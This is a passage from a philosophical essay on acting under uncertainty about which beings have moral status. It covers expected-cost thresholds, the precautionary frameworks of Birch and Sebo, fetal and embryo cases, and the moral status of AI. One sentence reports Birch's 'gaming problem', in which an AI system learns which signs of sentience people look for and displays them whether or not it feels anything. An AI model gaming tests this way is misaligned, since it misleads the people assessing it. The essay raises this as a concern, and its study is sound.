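Whether to protect the animal also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let H be the cost of wrongful exclusion and C the cost of wrongful inclusion, each measured by how much worse the mistake is than the right choice. If the animal has moral status with probability p, failing to protect it has an expected cost of p × H, and protecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Protecting it is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

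p > C / (C + H)

The table applies this to someone who is unsure which of the three accounts is right (0.53) and someone who is sure there is a single ground (0.32).

| Cost of wrongful exclusion | Protect if the probability is above | Verdict at 0.53 | Verdict at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the cost of wrongful inclusion | 0.09 | Protect | Protect |
| The same | 0.50 | Protect | Do not protect |
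| Half the cost of wrongful inclusion | 0.67 | Do not protect | Do not protect |

At 0.53, the verdict changes when H is about 0.89 times C.

Bensinger's claim that it is safer to err towards the disjunctive account therefore depends on how bad each error is. Suppose someone gives credence only to the disjunctive and conjunctive accounts. If wrongful exclusion is ten times as bad as wrongful inclusion, she should protect the animal as long as her credence in the disjunctive account is at least 11%. If wrongful exclusion is half as bad, she needs a credence of about 86%. So someone may have good reason to act as Bensinger recommends even if she agrees with Yuan, or good reason not to even if she agrees with Bensinger. The formula does not determine how bad each error is in practice, and it leaves out the error of ranking beings unequally once they are included.

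### Caution about killing

*Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012) applies this reasoning to eating meat. Someone may think that killing animals for food is probably permissible, but if it is wrong, it may be nearly as wrong as murder. Eating meat has no moral benefit of that size, so H is much larger than C. Even a fairly low probability that the killing is wrong is therefore a reason to stop eating meat.

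Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, reaches a similar conclusion without needing exact probabilities. In his example, Douglas kills a pig to eat because he likes the taste, although he has other food he would enjoy. Douglas has thought hard about whether the pig has significant moral status and still does not know. Guerrero thinks Douglas is blameworthy. He proposes that, in general, someone who knows that she does not know whether a living organism has significant moral status is blameworthy for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to.

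On this principle, Douglas is blameworthy even if pigs turn out to have no moral status. Similarly, someone who demolishes a building without checking for people inside is reckless even if it is empty. Guerrero also imagines extraterrestrials who are unsure whether humans matter, perhaps because we seem to them as pigs seem to us. We would want them to follow the principle and would think they ought to.

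Guerrero considers spelling out "compels" in terms of expected value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pig has significant moral status, and that if it does, killing it is 100 points worse than sparing it, before counting any benefit of the killing. Douglas should kill the pig only if the benefit is worth more than 50 points. The formula gives the same answer. If the benefit is worth 40 points, wrongful inclusion loses 40 points and wrongful exclusion loses 100 − 40 = 60, so he should spare the pig at any probability above 40%. But Guerrero prefers to say that the person must believe she has decisive moral reason to kill, because people can rarely put numbers on such things.

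Taken literally, the principle is very strict. Someone who is 95% sure that trees lack moral status does not know that they do, so she might be blameworthy for buying a wooden desk. Guerrero suggests that the principle could apply only to people whose confidence is below, say, 80%. This relaxed principle would sometimes conflict with the formula because it does not take the stakes into account. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in the conjunctive account and 0.1 each in the disjunctive account and sentience alone. She is about 85% confident that the animal in the example lacks moral status, so under the relaxed principle she may kill it. If wrongful exclusion is ten times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the formula implies that she should spare it.

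Moller (2011) argues in *Abortion and Moral Risk* that people should take moral risks seriously even after they have examined the arguments and made up their minds. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships before he became an abolitionist. He had seen how traders treated enslaved people, so his change of mind didn't come from learning new facts about it. People can therefore know all the relevant facts and still be terribly wrong about what matters.

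In another of Moller's examples, Frank, the dean of a medical school, has to choose between two research plans. His ten ethics advisers all agree that plan B is permissible, but four of them think that plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Even if the other six advisers are probably right about plan A, he seems to care too little about the possibility that they are wrong.

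Moller concludes that moral risk always or nearly always gives us a reason to avoid an act, but not always a decisive one. Nobody has to ruin their life to avoid a tiny chance of doing something slightly wrong. The strength of the reason depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be and how much the person would have to give up to avoid it. It also depends on whether avoiding the act would carry a moral risk of its own, and on whether the person is responsible for facing the choice, a factor the formula leaves out.

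Someone who gives up meat takes almost no moral risk, since hardly anyone thinks that eating vegetables is wrong. But Moller points out that a legal ban on abortion, which might prevent a serious wrong, might also impose enormous burdens on women for no good reason. The principle of moral caution in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* (Matheson 2021) tells a person not to do something that may be a serious wrong, but only if she knows that refraining is not wrong. It therefore applies to Douglas, who has other things to eat, but may not apply to an official whose decision to protect pigs would deprive farmers of their living.

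### Weatherson's case against hedging

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, describes moral hedging as weighing each theory's reasons by both their strength and the theory's likelihood. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, thinks people need not hedge this way. In his examples, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, though it might contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about meat and is fairly sure that eating steak is permissible. Both could easily avoid the risk. Weatherson agrees that it would be wrong for Carla to use the bottle, but he thinks Martha does nothing wrong by ordering the steak if eating meat is in fact permissible.

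One of Weatherson's arguments is against the principle that it is wrong to do something that might be wrong when you have an option that is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha is sure of this principle and almost sure that eating meat is permissible. Since she has some doubt, the principle implies that eating meat is wrong for her, so she should not be almost sure that it is permissible. She could avoid this contradiction only by being certain either way, which is absurd for such a hard question.

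Sepielli, in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, agrees that knowing an act might be wrong is not enough, because we also need to know how wrong it might be and what reasons favour it. Sepielli also distinguishes what a person should do given the moral truth from what she should do given her uncertainty. So Martha can consistently believe both that eating meat is probably permissible and that, given her uncertainty, she should not eat it.

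Weatherson relies more on an argument about motives. Bob could visit an art gallery on his way home. Beautiful art does not move him, and he is nearly certain that seeing it would do him no good. He is right about this. Some philosophers think that appreciating beauty is part of a good life, but Weatherson thinks Bob can reasonably ignore this possibility. To go to the gallery, he would have to care about his own welfare in the abstract and not about the things that make it up, such as health and friendship. Similarly, Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, so she could refuse the steak only because she wanted to avoid wrongdoing in the abstract. Weatherson agrees with the philosopher Michael Smith that this motive is a kind of fetish, since a good person rescues a drowning child because the child matters and not because rescuing children is right.

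MacAskill and colleagues reply that the gallery is a poor example, because Bob could do something more enjoyable with the time. Suppose instead that he has two equally long and easy ways home, one of which passes great architecture. If there is any chance that seeing it would be good for him, he should go that way.

Sepielli replies that Martha can refuse the steak for the cow's sake. She thinks its interests might matter, so she can care about them to some extent, just as someone can drive to a shop without being sure it is open. Sepielli adds that a bad motive for following a rule does not make the rule false. For example, people should keep their promises even though some keep them only to look good. This is a convincing answer to the charge of fetishism, because someone who is unsure about an animal's moral status can worry about the animal without thinking about her own moral record.

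On Weatherson's view, Frank should listen to the four advisers if they know something about plan A's effects that he does not, because he is then taking a factual risk. If they know the same facts and merely accept a moral theory that he rejects, he can ignore them. By the same reasoning, the 0.7 probability that the animal in the example is sentient should affect what we do, but our credences in the two accounts should not. We should act on whichever account is true, using a probability of 0.772 if it is the disjunctive account and 0.007 if it is the conjunctive account. This does not help someone who does not know which account is true.

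Weatherson accepts that people may not know which moral norms apply to them. He compares Hannah, whose spouse falls ill after they eat at a restaurant she had every reason to trust, with Hannibal, a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's education but not his daughter's. Hannah has no reason to feel guilty when she discovers her mistake, but Hannibal does, even though he sincerely thought he was doing the right thing. The comparison is good evidence that a sincere moral mistake is not always an excuse. But Hannibal had no doubts. If he had suspected he was wronging his daughter, it is hard to see why he should have ignored the suspicion.

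### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Weatherson compares arguments for moral caution with Pascal's Wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The formula has a similar problem. If wrongly excluding something is a million times as bad as wrongly including it, we should protect anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of having moral status. Guerrero imagines a hyper-vigilant person who worries that bacteria, bricks and trucks might have moral status. If the stakes were high enough, it seems she could hardly do anything.

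Guerrero thinks most of us can reasonably dismiss such worries, but that someone who really has them should take them seriously. If she is unsure whether trees matter morally but sure that plastic doesn't, she should choose a plastic bag over a paper one, other things being equal. When she needs antibiotics, her health is a serious moral reason to take them despite her doubts about bacteria. This reply works if the stakes for the bacteria are moderate, but if she thinks killing them might be a million times worse than dying herself, her health will not outweigh the risk.

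However, a small credence in a moral view does not always determine what someone should do. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries who fail to give much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. Using an estimate that $3,200 given to an effective charity saves a child's life, MacAskill and colleagues calculate very roughly that someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's conclusion should give the money, while someone with less than 1% credence could reasonably keep it. The calculation gives a sensible result because the stakes are large but limited.

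For theories with unlimited stakes, one option is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a thousand. But suppose there is a one-in-two-thousand chance that insects have moral status. With this cut-off, insects would count for nothing, even if we were about to kill a trillion of them. If the uncertainty is about which account is true, killing more insects does not make it more likely that any of them matters, so the probability stays below the cut-off. Any cut-off will also be somewhat arbitrary.

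Nobody has a fully satisfying solution, but the problem mainly affects cases like bricks and bacteria. In the example, the animal's probability of moral status was 0.53, or about 0.15 for the person who strongly favoured the conjunctive account. Someone who rejects Pascal's Wager can still think those probabilities are high enough to matter.

### The lack of a common unit

The formula compares H with C, but the two may come from different moral theories. It is unclear how to compare them if each theory has its own scale.

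A puzzle about money shows what can go wrong. You hold one of two envelopes and know only that one contains twice as much as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain twice as much as yours or half as much, which would make it worth 1.25 times as much on average, so it seems you should switch. But after switching, you could use the same argument to switch back.

The same thing can happen with moral status. If a being's highest score determines its status, Ann and the dog are equals, but if the lowest score does, Ann counts nine times as much as the dog. Suppose you think these two rules are equally likely to be right, and you can save either Ann or two dogs.

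| Unit | Who is saved | Value on the highest-score rule | Value on the lowest-score rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann counts as 1 | Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann counts as 1 | Two dogs | 2 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| A dog counts as 1 | Ann | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| A dog counts as 1 | Two dogs | 2 | 2 | 2 |

You should save the dogs if Ann's value is the unit, but Ann if a dog's value is the unit. Your beliefs about the ratio between the two values are the same in both calculations, but using a dog's value as the unit makes far more seem to be at stake if the lowest-score rule is true.

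One solution is to always use human beings as the unit. We know from experience how bad our own pain is, and we use this to estimate how bad pain might be for animals. Learning more about how brains produce pain would not normally make our own pain matter less. An ordinary adult also has moral status on all the accounts, which makes such an adult a natural fixed point.

This works well when we are unsure what animals feel, but less well when we are unsure which features matter, because Ann may matter for different reasons on different theories. She may matter on one theory because of her pleasures and pains, and on another because of her authority over her own life. She matters on both, but this does not show that she matters equally on both.

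MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons between theories often make sense. In one of their examples, Rebecca is unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or self-realisation. She can choose a life with almost nothing but pleasure, a life with almost nothing but self-realisation, or one with nearly as much of each. The third seems the sensible choice, although the philosopher James Hudson had used pleasure and self-realisation as an example of values that obviously cannot be compared. Where theories do not share a unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose a statistical method for putting them on the same scale, so that no theory has more influence just because it uses larger numbers.

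A rough comparison is often enough. For the person who thinks the animal has a 53% chance of moral status, the verdict depends only on whether wrongful exclusion is more or less than about nine-tenths as bad as wrongful inclusion. If she is confident that it is several times as bad, she does not need to know whether it is three times as bad or thirty.

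## The costs of including too many and too few

Whether wrongful exclusion is several times as bad as wrongful inclusion depends on what harm each mistake does and to whom. The harms of wrongful exclusion are better documented, partly because some of its victims survived to describe them.

### People and animals left out

When Kate Bainbridge was 26, an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, so nobody told her why she had a feeding tube. Once she could use a keyboard, she reported that she had been aware, that having her airway suctioned had been painful and terrifying, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) concludes from her case that nobody should simply presume that a patient feels nothing when she realistically might.

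Other patients have shown awareness without recovering. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Birch describes how Adrian Owen's research group put patients presumed vegetative into brain scanners and asked them yes-or-no questions, telling them to imagine playing tennis for yes and finding their way around their house for no. Some answered clearly, producing the same two patterns of brain activity as healthy people. Newborn babies were less able to show that people were wrong about them. In the 1980s surgeons did not routinely give them anaesthetics, until a public campaign changed the practice, and later evidence showed that the campaigners were right.

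These were mistakes about the facts. Bainbridge's doctors would presumably have agreed that a conscious patient's pain matters. Other exclusions were moral mistakes, or mistakes of both kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have routinely denied moral status, or full moral status, to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people, and that American doctors used to let infants with Down syndrome die.

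How much good it does to correct a factual mistake depends on which account is true. Bainbridge could still reason, so once people knew she was conscious, all the main accounts implied that she had moral status. But if moral status requires rational agency, learning that newborns feel pain gives a surgeon no reason to use an anaesthetic for the baby's own sake.

In Sebo's view, Western philosophers have tended to overestimate what it takes to matter morally and to underestimate how many beings have it, and they have gradually been correcting both errors. Many once thought that only rational agents mattered, but many now think sentience is enough. Many also thought that only vertebrates could be sentient, but many now take seriously the possibility that invertebrates are too. Sebo infers that today's moral circle is probably still too small, since it would be surprising if this generation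 were the first to include everyone who matters.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. People judge the past by present standards, so if standards become more inclusive for any reason, earlier generations will seem to have excluded too many. People have also stopped believing that they owe anything to sacred trees or the spirits of the dead, and few modern philosophers regard that as a mistake. The cases of Bainbridge and the newborns are better evidence because the doctors were wrong by standards they already held.

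### How the two errors compare

Wrongly excluding a being harms that being, while wrongly including a thing does it no good and harms whoever made sacrifices for it. Sebo concludes that it is worse to treat someone as an object than to treat something as a subject, which is right when the sacrifice is small. Boiling a crab that can feel is much worse than needlessly stunning one that cannot. But there is no upper limit on what people might give up. If scientists abandon a line of research to protect cells that feel nothing, and patients die because no cure is found, those patients lose as much as the victims of many wrongful exclusions.

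The number of animals affected is a reason for caution about excluding them. Sebo (2025), in *The Moral Circle*, objects that people use hundreds of billions of vertebrates and trillions of invertebrates every year, often unnecessarily. Elsewhere he estimates that insecticides kill quadrillions of insects a year. If insects matter even slightly, that could be an enormous wrong. But wrongly including so many insects could also do serious harm, because farmers who gave up insecticides for the insects' sake could lose crops that people need.

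People can repeal a law that protects too much, but they cannot undo a death or a life spent in pain. Still, some precautions do lasting damage. Birch discusses the closure of British schools in 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19. Critics warned that the closures put children at risk of isolation and abuse, and of lower incomes and shorter lives as adults. The example shows how protecting one group can burden another, although it is not a case of wrongful inclusion, because the people the closures protected certainly mattered.

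Victims of wrongful exclusion are usually less able to complain than victims of wrongful inclusion. Birch points out that political parties have a strong incentive to put voters ahead of everyone else, including children, animals and patients who cannot communicate. A farmer who faces a pointless regulation can vote, sue or write to the newspapers, but a wrongly excluded chicken can do none of these things. This gives us reason to expect wrongful exclusions to last longer, though it does not make each of them worse. Some victims of wrongful inclusion cannot complain either. For example, a sick child may never learn that research abandoned because of a wrongful inclusion would have produced a cure.

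Which error does more harm therefore depends on the area. In hospitals, assuming that an unresponsive patient can feel pain requires little more than painkillers, but a ban on medical research could lead to many deaths. In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki suggests that Birch needs a justification more sensitive to such differences for giving priority to avoiding under-attribution (failing to recognise sentience where it exists).

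### Fetuses and embryos

Nature's *Can AI feel distress?*, a review of Birch's book, warns that we will needlessly restrict people's freedoms if we are too quick to say that something can suffer. The danger is particularly clear in pregnancy, where protecting a fetus that might be able to suffer can mean controlling the body of a person who certainly can.

Scientists disagree about when a fetus can first feel anything. In 2010 a working group of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded that a fetus could not feel pain before 24 weeks, because the necessary connections to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had not formed. One of its members, Stuart Derbyshire, had argued against fetal pain since the 1990s, but in 2020 he and John Bockmann argued that pain may not require the cortex, and that working connections to a forerunner of the cortex exist from about 12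 weeks. The College's 2022 report still judged pain before 28 weeks unlikely.

Birch takes the earliest estimate with credible evidence behind it and treats fetuses as possibly sentient from the start of the second trimester. About 90% of abortions in high-income countries happen before then. For later abortions, he thinks doctors should be honest about the uncertainty and that pain relief may sometimes be appropriate. He denies that sentience makes abortion wrong, since sentience alone does not make a being a person with a right to life.

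Even if a fetus had full moral status, abortion might still be permissible. In a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, someone connects you to another adult while you sleep, and that adult will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson thought you may disconnect yourself, because the right to life does not include a right to use another person's body. Many philosophers dispute the comparison with pregnancy. But if she is right, wrongly including a fetus among those who matter need not take away women's freedom, provided that lawmakers treat who matters and what others must do for them as separate questions.

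Embryos raise a different problem, because a two-week-old embryo has no sentience, sociality or rational agency. It has moral status only if something else gives it that status, such as human life or the potential to develop these features. Britain nevertheless forbids research on human embryos after 14 days. The committee that proposed the limit in 1984 justified it on the grounds that an embryo can no longer split into identical twins once a structure called the primitive streak appears, at about 15 days. Birch finds this a weak basis for moral status. He thinks a rule based only on sentience could allow research far beyond what current technology can do, but he does not propose such a rule because he considers the sanctity of human life a reasonable concern too.

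For more than thirty years, the 14-day limit on embryo research hardly restricted scientists, since nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory that long until 2016. Scientists then began to call for a limit of at least 28 days. A wrongful inclusion can do almost no harm when people adopt it but become much more harmful later.

### Where the list of grounds stops

A philosopher who accepts three sufficient grounds may find it hard to refuse a fourth. *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?* (Ladak, 2023) reviews nine proposals: sentience, consciousness, cognition, life, information, social relations, behaviour, potential and membership of a class. Treating all nine as sufficient would give everything moral standing. Luciano Floridi's information criterion would do so by itself, because everything that exists, including rocks, carries information.

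The disjunctive account "sentience or sociality or rational agency" lists three grounds for moral value, and anyone who wants to add a fourth has to argue for it. The list grows without limit only if people add every ground that might conceivably be right. That problem comes from unlimited caution, not from the disjunctive account, and a cautious supporter of the conjunctive account would face it too.

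A principle for deciding what belongs on the list would still help. In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) uses sentience. DeGrazia compares a plant's need for water with a car's need for oil, much as Perry compared a cactus with a laptop. Neither the plant nor the car can care what happens to it, so DeGrazia thinks neither has interests. Requiring sentience excludes plants and ecosystems, but also Vulcans.

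Ladak prefers to ask whether a being has interests that matter to it. A plant fails this test because, even if it has interests, there is no subject for them to matter to. A creature that only ever sees colours also fails, since it is a subject without interests. A Vulcan passes because it is a subject and has interests. Ladak is unsure about sophisticated agents with no experiences, since they would say that their goals mattered to them. As with Delon's account, one could object that the test is a single ground that can be met in two ways. A defender of several grounds can answer that having such interests is only an enabling condition, not a ground.

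Corporations are a harder case than plants. A company makes plans, responds to reasons and cooperates with others without any experiences of its own. If rational agency is enough for moral value without consciousness, breaking up a company would seem to wrong the company itself. Perhaps only its directors and staff reason, and the company's decisions are just a record of theirs. Requiring consciousness excludes companies more simply, but it also excludes zombies. A company's legal personhood does not help to decide this. As Sebo says of rivers, we can give a thing legal rights for the sake of humans and animals, whether or not it matters for its own sake.

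### Sebo's threshold

In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) explains the rule he defends in his book: if there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a being matters, we should give it at least some consideration when our decisions affect it. This chance reflects doubt about which features are enough for a being to matter and about which beings have them. Sebo thinks all vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems meet this threshold.

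Sebo's threshold is so low that it hardly matters which account someone favours. Suppose a person is 99% confident in the conjunctive account and 1% confident in the disjunctive account. She is sure that an octopus cannot reflect on reasons, but thinks it 90% likely to be sentient. The octopus then has a 0.9% chance of moral status, which is nine times Sebo's threshold of 0.1%.

Passing the test may not benefit the octopus much. Sebo's rule forbids ignoring a being that meets the threshold, but it does not settle how much people should give up for that being, or whether a being with a higher chance of mattering deserves more consideration. For some beings, the right response might only be more research. Sebo favours much larger changes, including an end to industrial animal farming, but those depend on further claims about what we owe to the beings we include.

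### Birch's proportionate precautions

Birch starts from the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which he thinks every reasonable moral view accepts. Suffering is gratuitous if there is no good reason for the activity that causes it, or if those responsible have not taken proportionate steps to prevent it.

Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, applies the duty under uncertainty by replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with the more practical question of whether it is a "sentience candidate". A being is a candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore, and we know enough to design precautions. It is an "investigation priority" if the evidence falls short but further research could change that, and human activity affects the being in ways that might call for precautions. Birch classes adult insects as candidates,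 and spiders and insect larvae as investigation priorities. Someone who boils a crab alive without considering stunning it first is therefore reckless or negligent, even if he sincerely believes that crabs feel nothing.

A precaution is proportionate if it passes four tests:

- **Permissibility in principle:** it is compatible with basic rights and shared values.
- **Adequacy:** it reduces the risk to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible option can.
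- **Reasonable necessity:** it imposes no more cost than that requires.
- **Consistency:** it fits with how we treat similar cases, unless there is a good reason for the difference.

Stunning a crab seems to pass all four tests. Birch also argues for banning octopus farming because he doubts it could be done humanely, but he thinks lobster farming could continue with reforms.

Birch wants randomly selected panels of citizens to apply the tests. Scientists can say how likely an animal is to suffer, but they have no special authority to decide how much human benefit would justify the risk. However, a panel of humans may favour humans. Birch also looks for policies that every reasonable view can accept, and John Adenitire has raised the related objection that this could let defenders of the status quo veto reforms, as long as their views were reasonable.

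Birch's approach handles the cost of wrongful inclusion better than Sebo's threshold because it requires considering what others would lose from each precaution. But it covers only beings that might be sentient, so a Vulcan would receive no protection, however likely it was that agency is enough for moral status. Sebo counts this restriction as one of the few real disagreements between the two books.

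### Matching each protection to its ground

We could include possible agents without making caution too burdensome by giving each being only the protections that its possible features would call for. Ladak describes such a proposal by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer. A being needs sentience to have a right not to suffer pain, but a right to freedom may instead require goals and the ability to make rational choices. Quinn's distinction between humanity and respect supports a similar approach.

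| Possible ground | Protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Freedom from pain and distress | Stun a crab before boiling it |
| Rational agency | Freedom from interference and deception | Let a Vulcan carry on with her research |
| Sociality | Freedom from isolation | Keep a sociable animal with its companions |

Matching protections to the capacities a being may have makes both errors smaller. If crabs feel nothing, the cook has wasted a little effort on sparing them pain, but nobody has had to treat them as beings with plans to respect. If Vulcans have no moral status, people have put up with some inconvenience without spending money on painkillers for beings that cannot feel pain. Birch treats abortion similarly. A fetus's possible sentience is a reason to consider pain relief, while a right to life depends on other features.

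A supporter of the conjunctive account will object that a Vulcan's agency doesn't entitle it to any protection. But if she has some doubt about her account, she can still accept the policy, because doing so risks little.

The method works less well for killing. Many people think it is wrong to kill a happy animal painlessly, which suggests that sentience gives some protection against death, and agency seems to give much more. The stakes are often highest in deciding whether a particular being may be killed, and there is no easy precaution between killing it and letting it live. Protections can also conflict. If a patient who might be a competent agent refuses a painkiller, her doctor cannot fully respect the refusal and also relieve the pain.

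### Artificial minds

In animals, scientists can look for nervous systems like ours as evidence of feeling. Artificial systems may show obvious agency but little reliable evidence of feeling, so it could matter a great deal whether agency alone is enough for moral value.

Sebo helped produce two statements in 2024 (Blog of the APA, *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, 2025). The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness states that there is a realistic chance that all vertebrates and many invertebrates are conscious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report by Robert Long, Sebo, Birch, Chalmers and others, reaches a similar conclusion about near-future AI. It describes consciousness and robust agency as two ways an AI system might come to matter morally.

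A system is more likely to matter if there is more than one route to mattering, as with the animal whose features were uncertain. Birch co-wrote the report, but according to Sebo he has expressed doubt about this kind of argument.

Ladak considers whether to damage a non-sentient AI for a small human benefit. Ladak gives 70% credence to the view that only sentient beings matter and 30% to the view that some others do too. On the first view, damaging the AI is worth 1 and leaving it alone is worth −1. On the second, damaging it is worth −10 and leaving it alone is worth 0. The expected values are −2.3 for damaging it and −0.7 for leaving it alone, so we should leave it alone. With these stakes, that holds as long as our credence in the second view is above one in six.

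The decision is harder when the stakes are high on both sides. Eric Schwitzgebel's "full rights dilemma" (2023) concerns AI systems that might be persons or might fall far short of it. If we give them full rights, we may sacrifice real human interests for things with no interests worth the sacrifice, but if we refuse, we may do terrible wrongs to persons. A firefighter who can save either one human or two such systems has to decide whose life to save, and matching protections to grounds does not help her do that. A compromise that gives the systems half the rights of a person would still wrong them if they are persons.

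Engineers could make the dilemma more common without meaning to. DeGrazia points out that advances that make robots better at chores, surgery and companionship might also make them sentient, and using them could then amount to exploitation or even slavery. Tests for sentience may not give a clear warning. Birch worries about the gaming problem, in which an AI system or its designer learns which signs people look for and produces them whether or not the system feels anything.

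One response is to avoid creating systems that might be sentient. Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. This would prevent both errors, but it might forgo large economic benefits that could make human lives easier. Birch proposes licences and codes of practice for companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating sentient AI. He thinks regulation should stay ahead of the technology because it may advance quickly.

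Sebo makes his most recent statement of the case in *Who Matters*, an April 2026 interview on the Norton Learning Blog. He claims only that we cannot rule out moral value in AI systems or insects, and that mistakes would be extremely harmful. The argument needs the threshold of one in a thousand to be persuasive, because we cannot strictly rule out moral value in bricks either. There must be some positive reason to put the chance at or above that threshold.

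### A public criterion that is hard to abuse

Even a correct account of moral status could work badly as a rule for officials. Suppose an examiner tests people for sentience, sociality and rational agency, and each test wrongly fails one in ten of those who have the feature. If the mistakes are independent, about 27% of people with all three features will lose their status when they must pass every test, compared with 0.1% when passing one is enough.

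The figures reverse for things that have none of the features. If the examiner wrongly passes 10% of them on each test, the disjunctive rule admits about 27% of them and the conjunctive rule admits 0.1%. A disjunctive rule is therefore safer only where wrongly excluding something is worse than wrongly including it, as is surely the case among human beings.

A prejudiced examiner's mistakes will be correlated across tests. Someone who despises a group may decide that its members feel, love and reason less, and fail them on every test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a practical argument for the law to treat being human as enough for full moral status, so that nobody has to measure anyone's capacities. If the law uses a capacity instead, people may set the required level differently and exclude those they find it convenient to exclude, such as people convicted of drug offences.

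The argument does not show that being human is a ground of moral status. Someone who lacked full moral status would be protected mainly for the sake of others, who might lose protection next. But newborns and severely impaired people would at least be safe while philosophers disagreed about the reason. No wording is completely secure, since oppressors have often denied that their victims were fully human. The word "human" is also not precise enough by itself, because an embryo is human too. A law that protects every human who has been born is easier to apply, though it leaves the treatment of fetuses to separate rules.

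The criterion also has to be sufficient without being necessary, or it would leave out every animal. Animal law can use equally plain categories. In 2021 Birch led a team that reviewed the evidence for sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives and recommended that the British government include them in its animal welfare law, and the government agreed. An inspector can recognise a crab without measuring what it feels, even though being a crab is not what makes it matter. Parliament can extend the list when the evidence changes.
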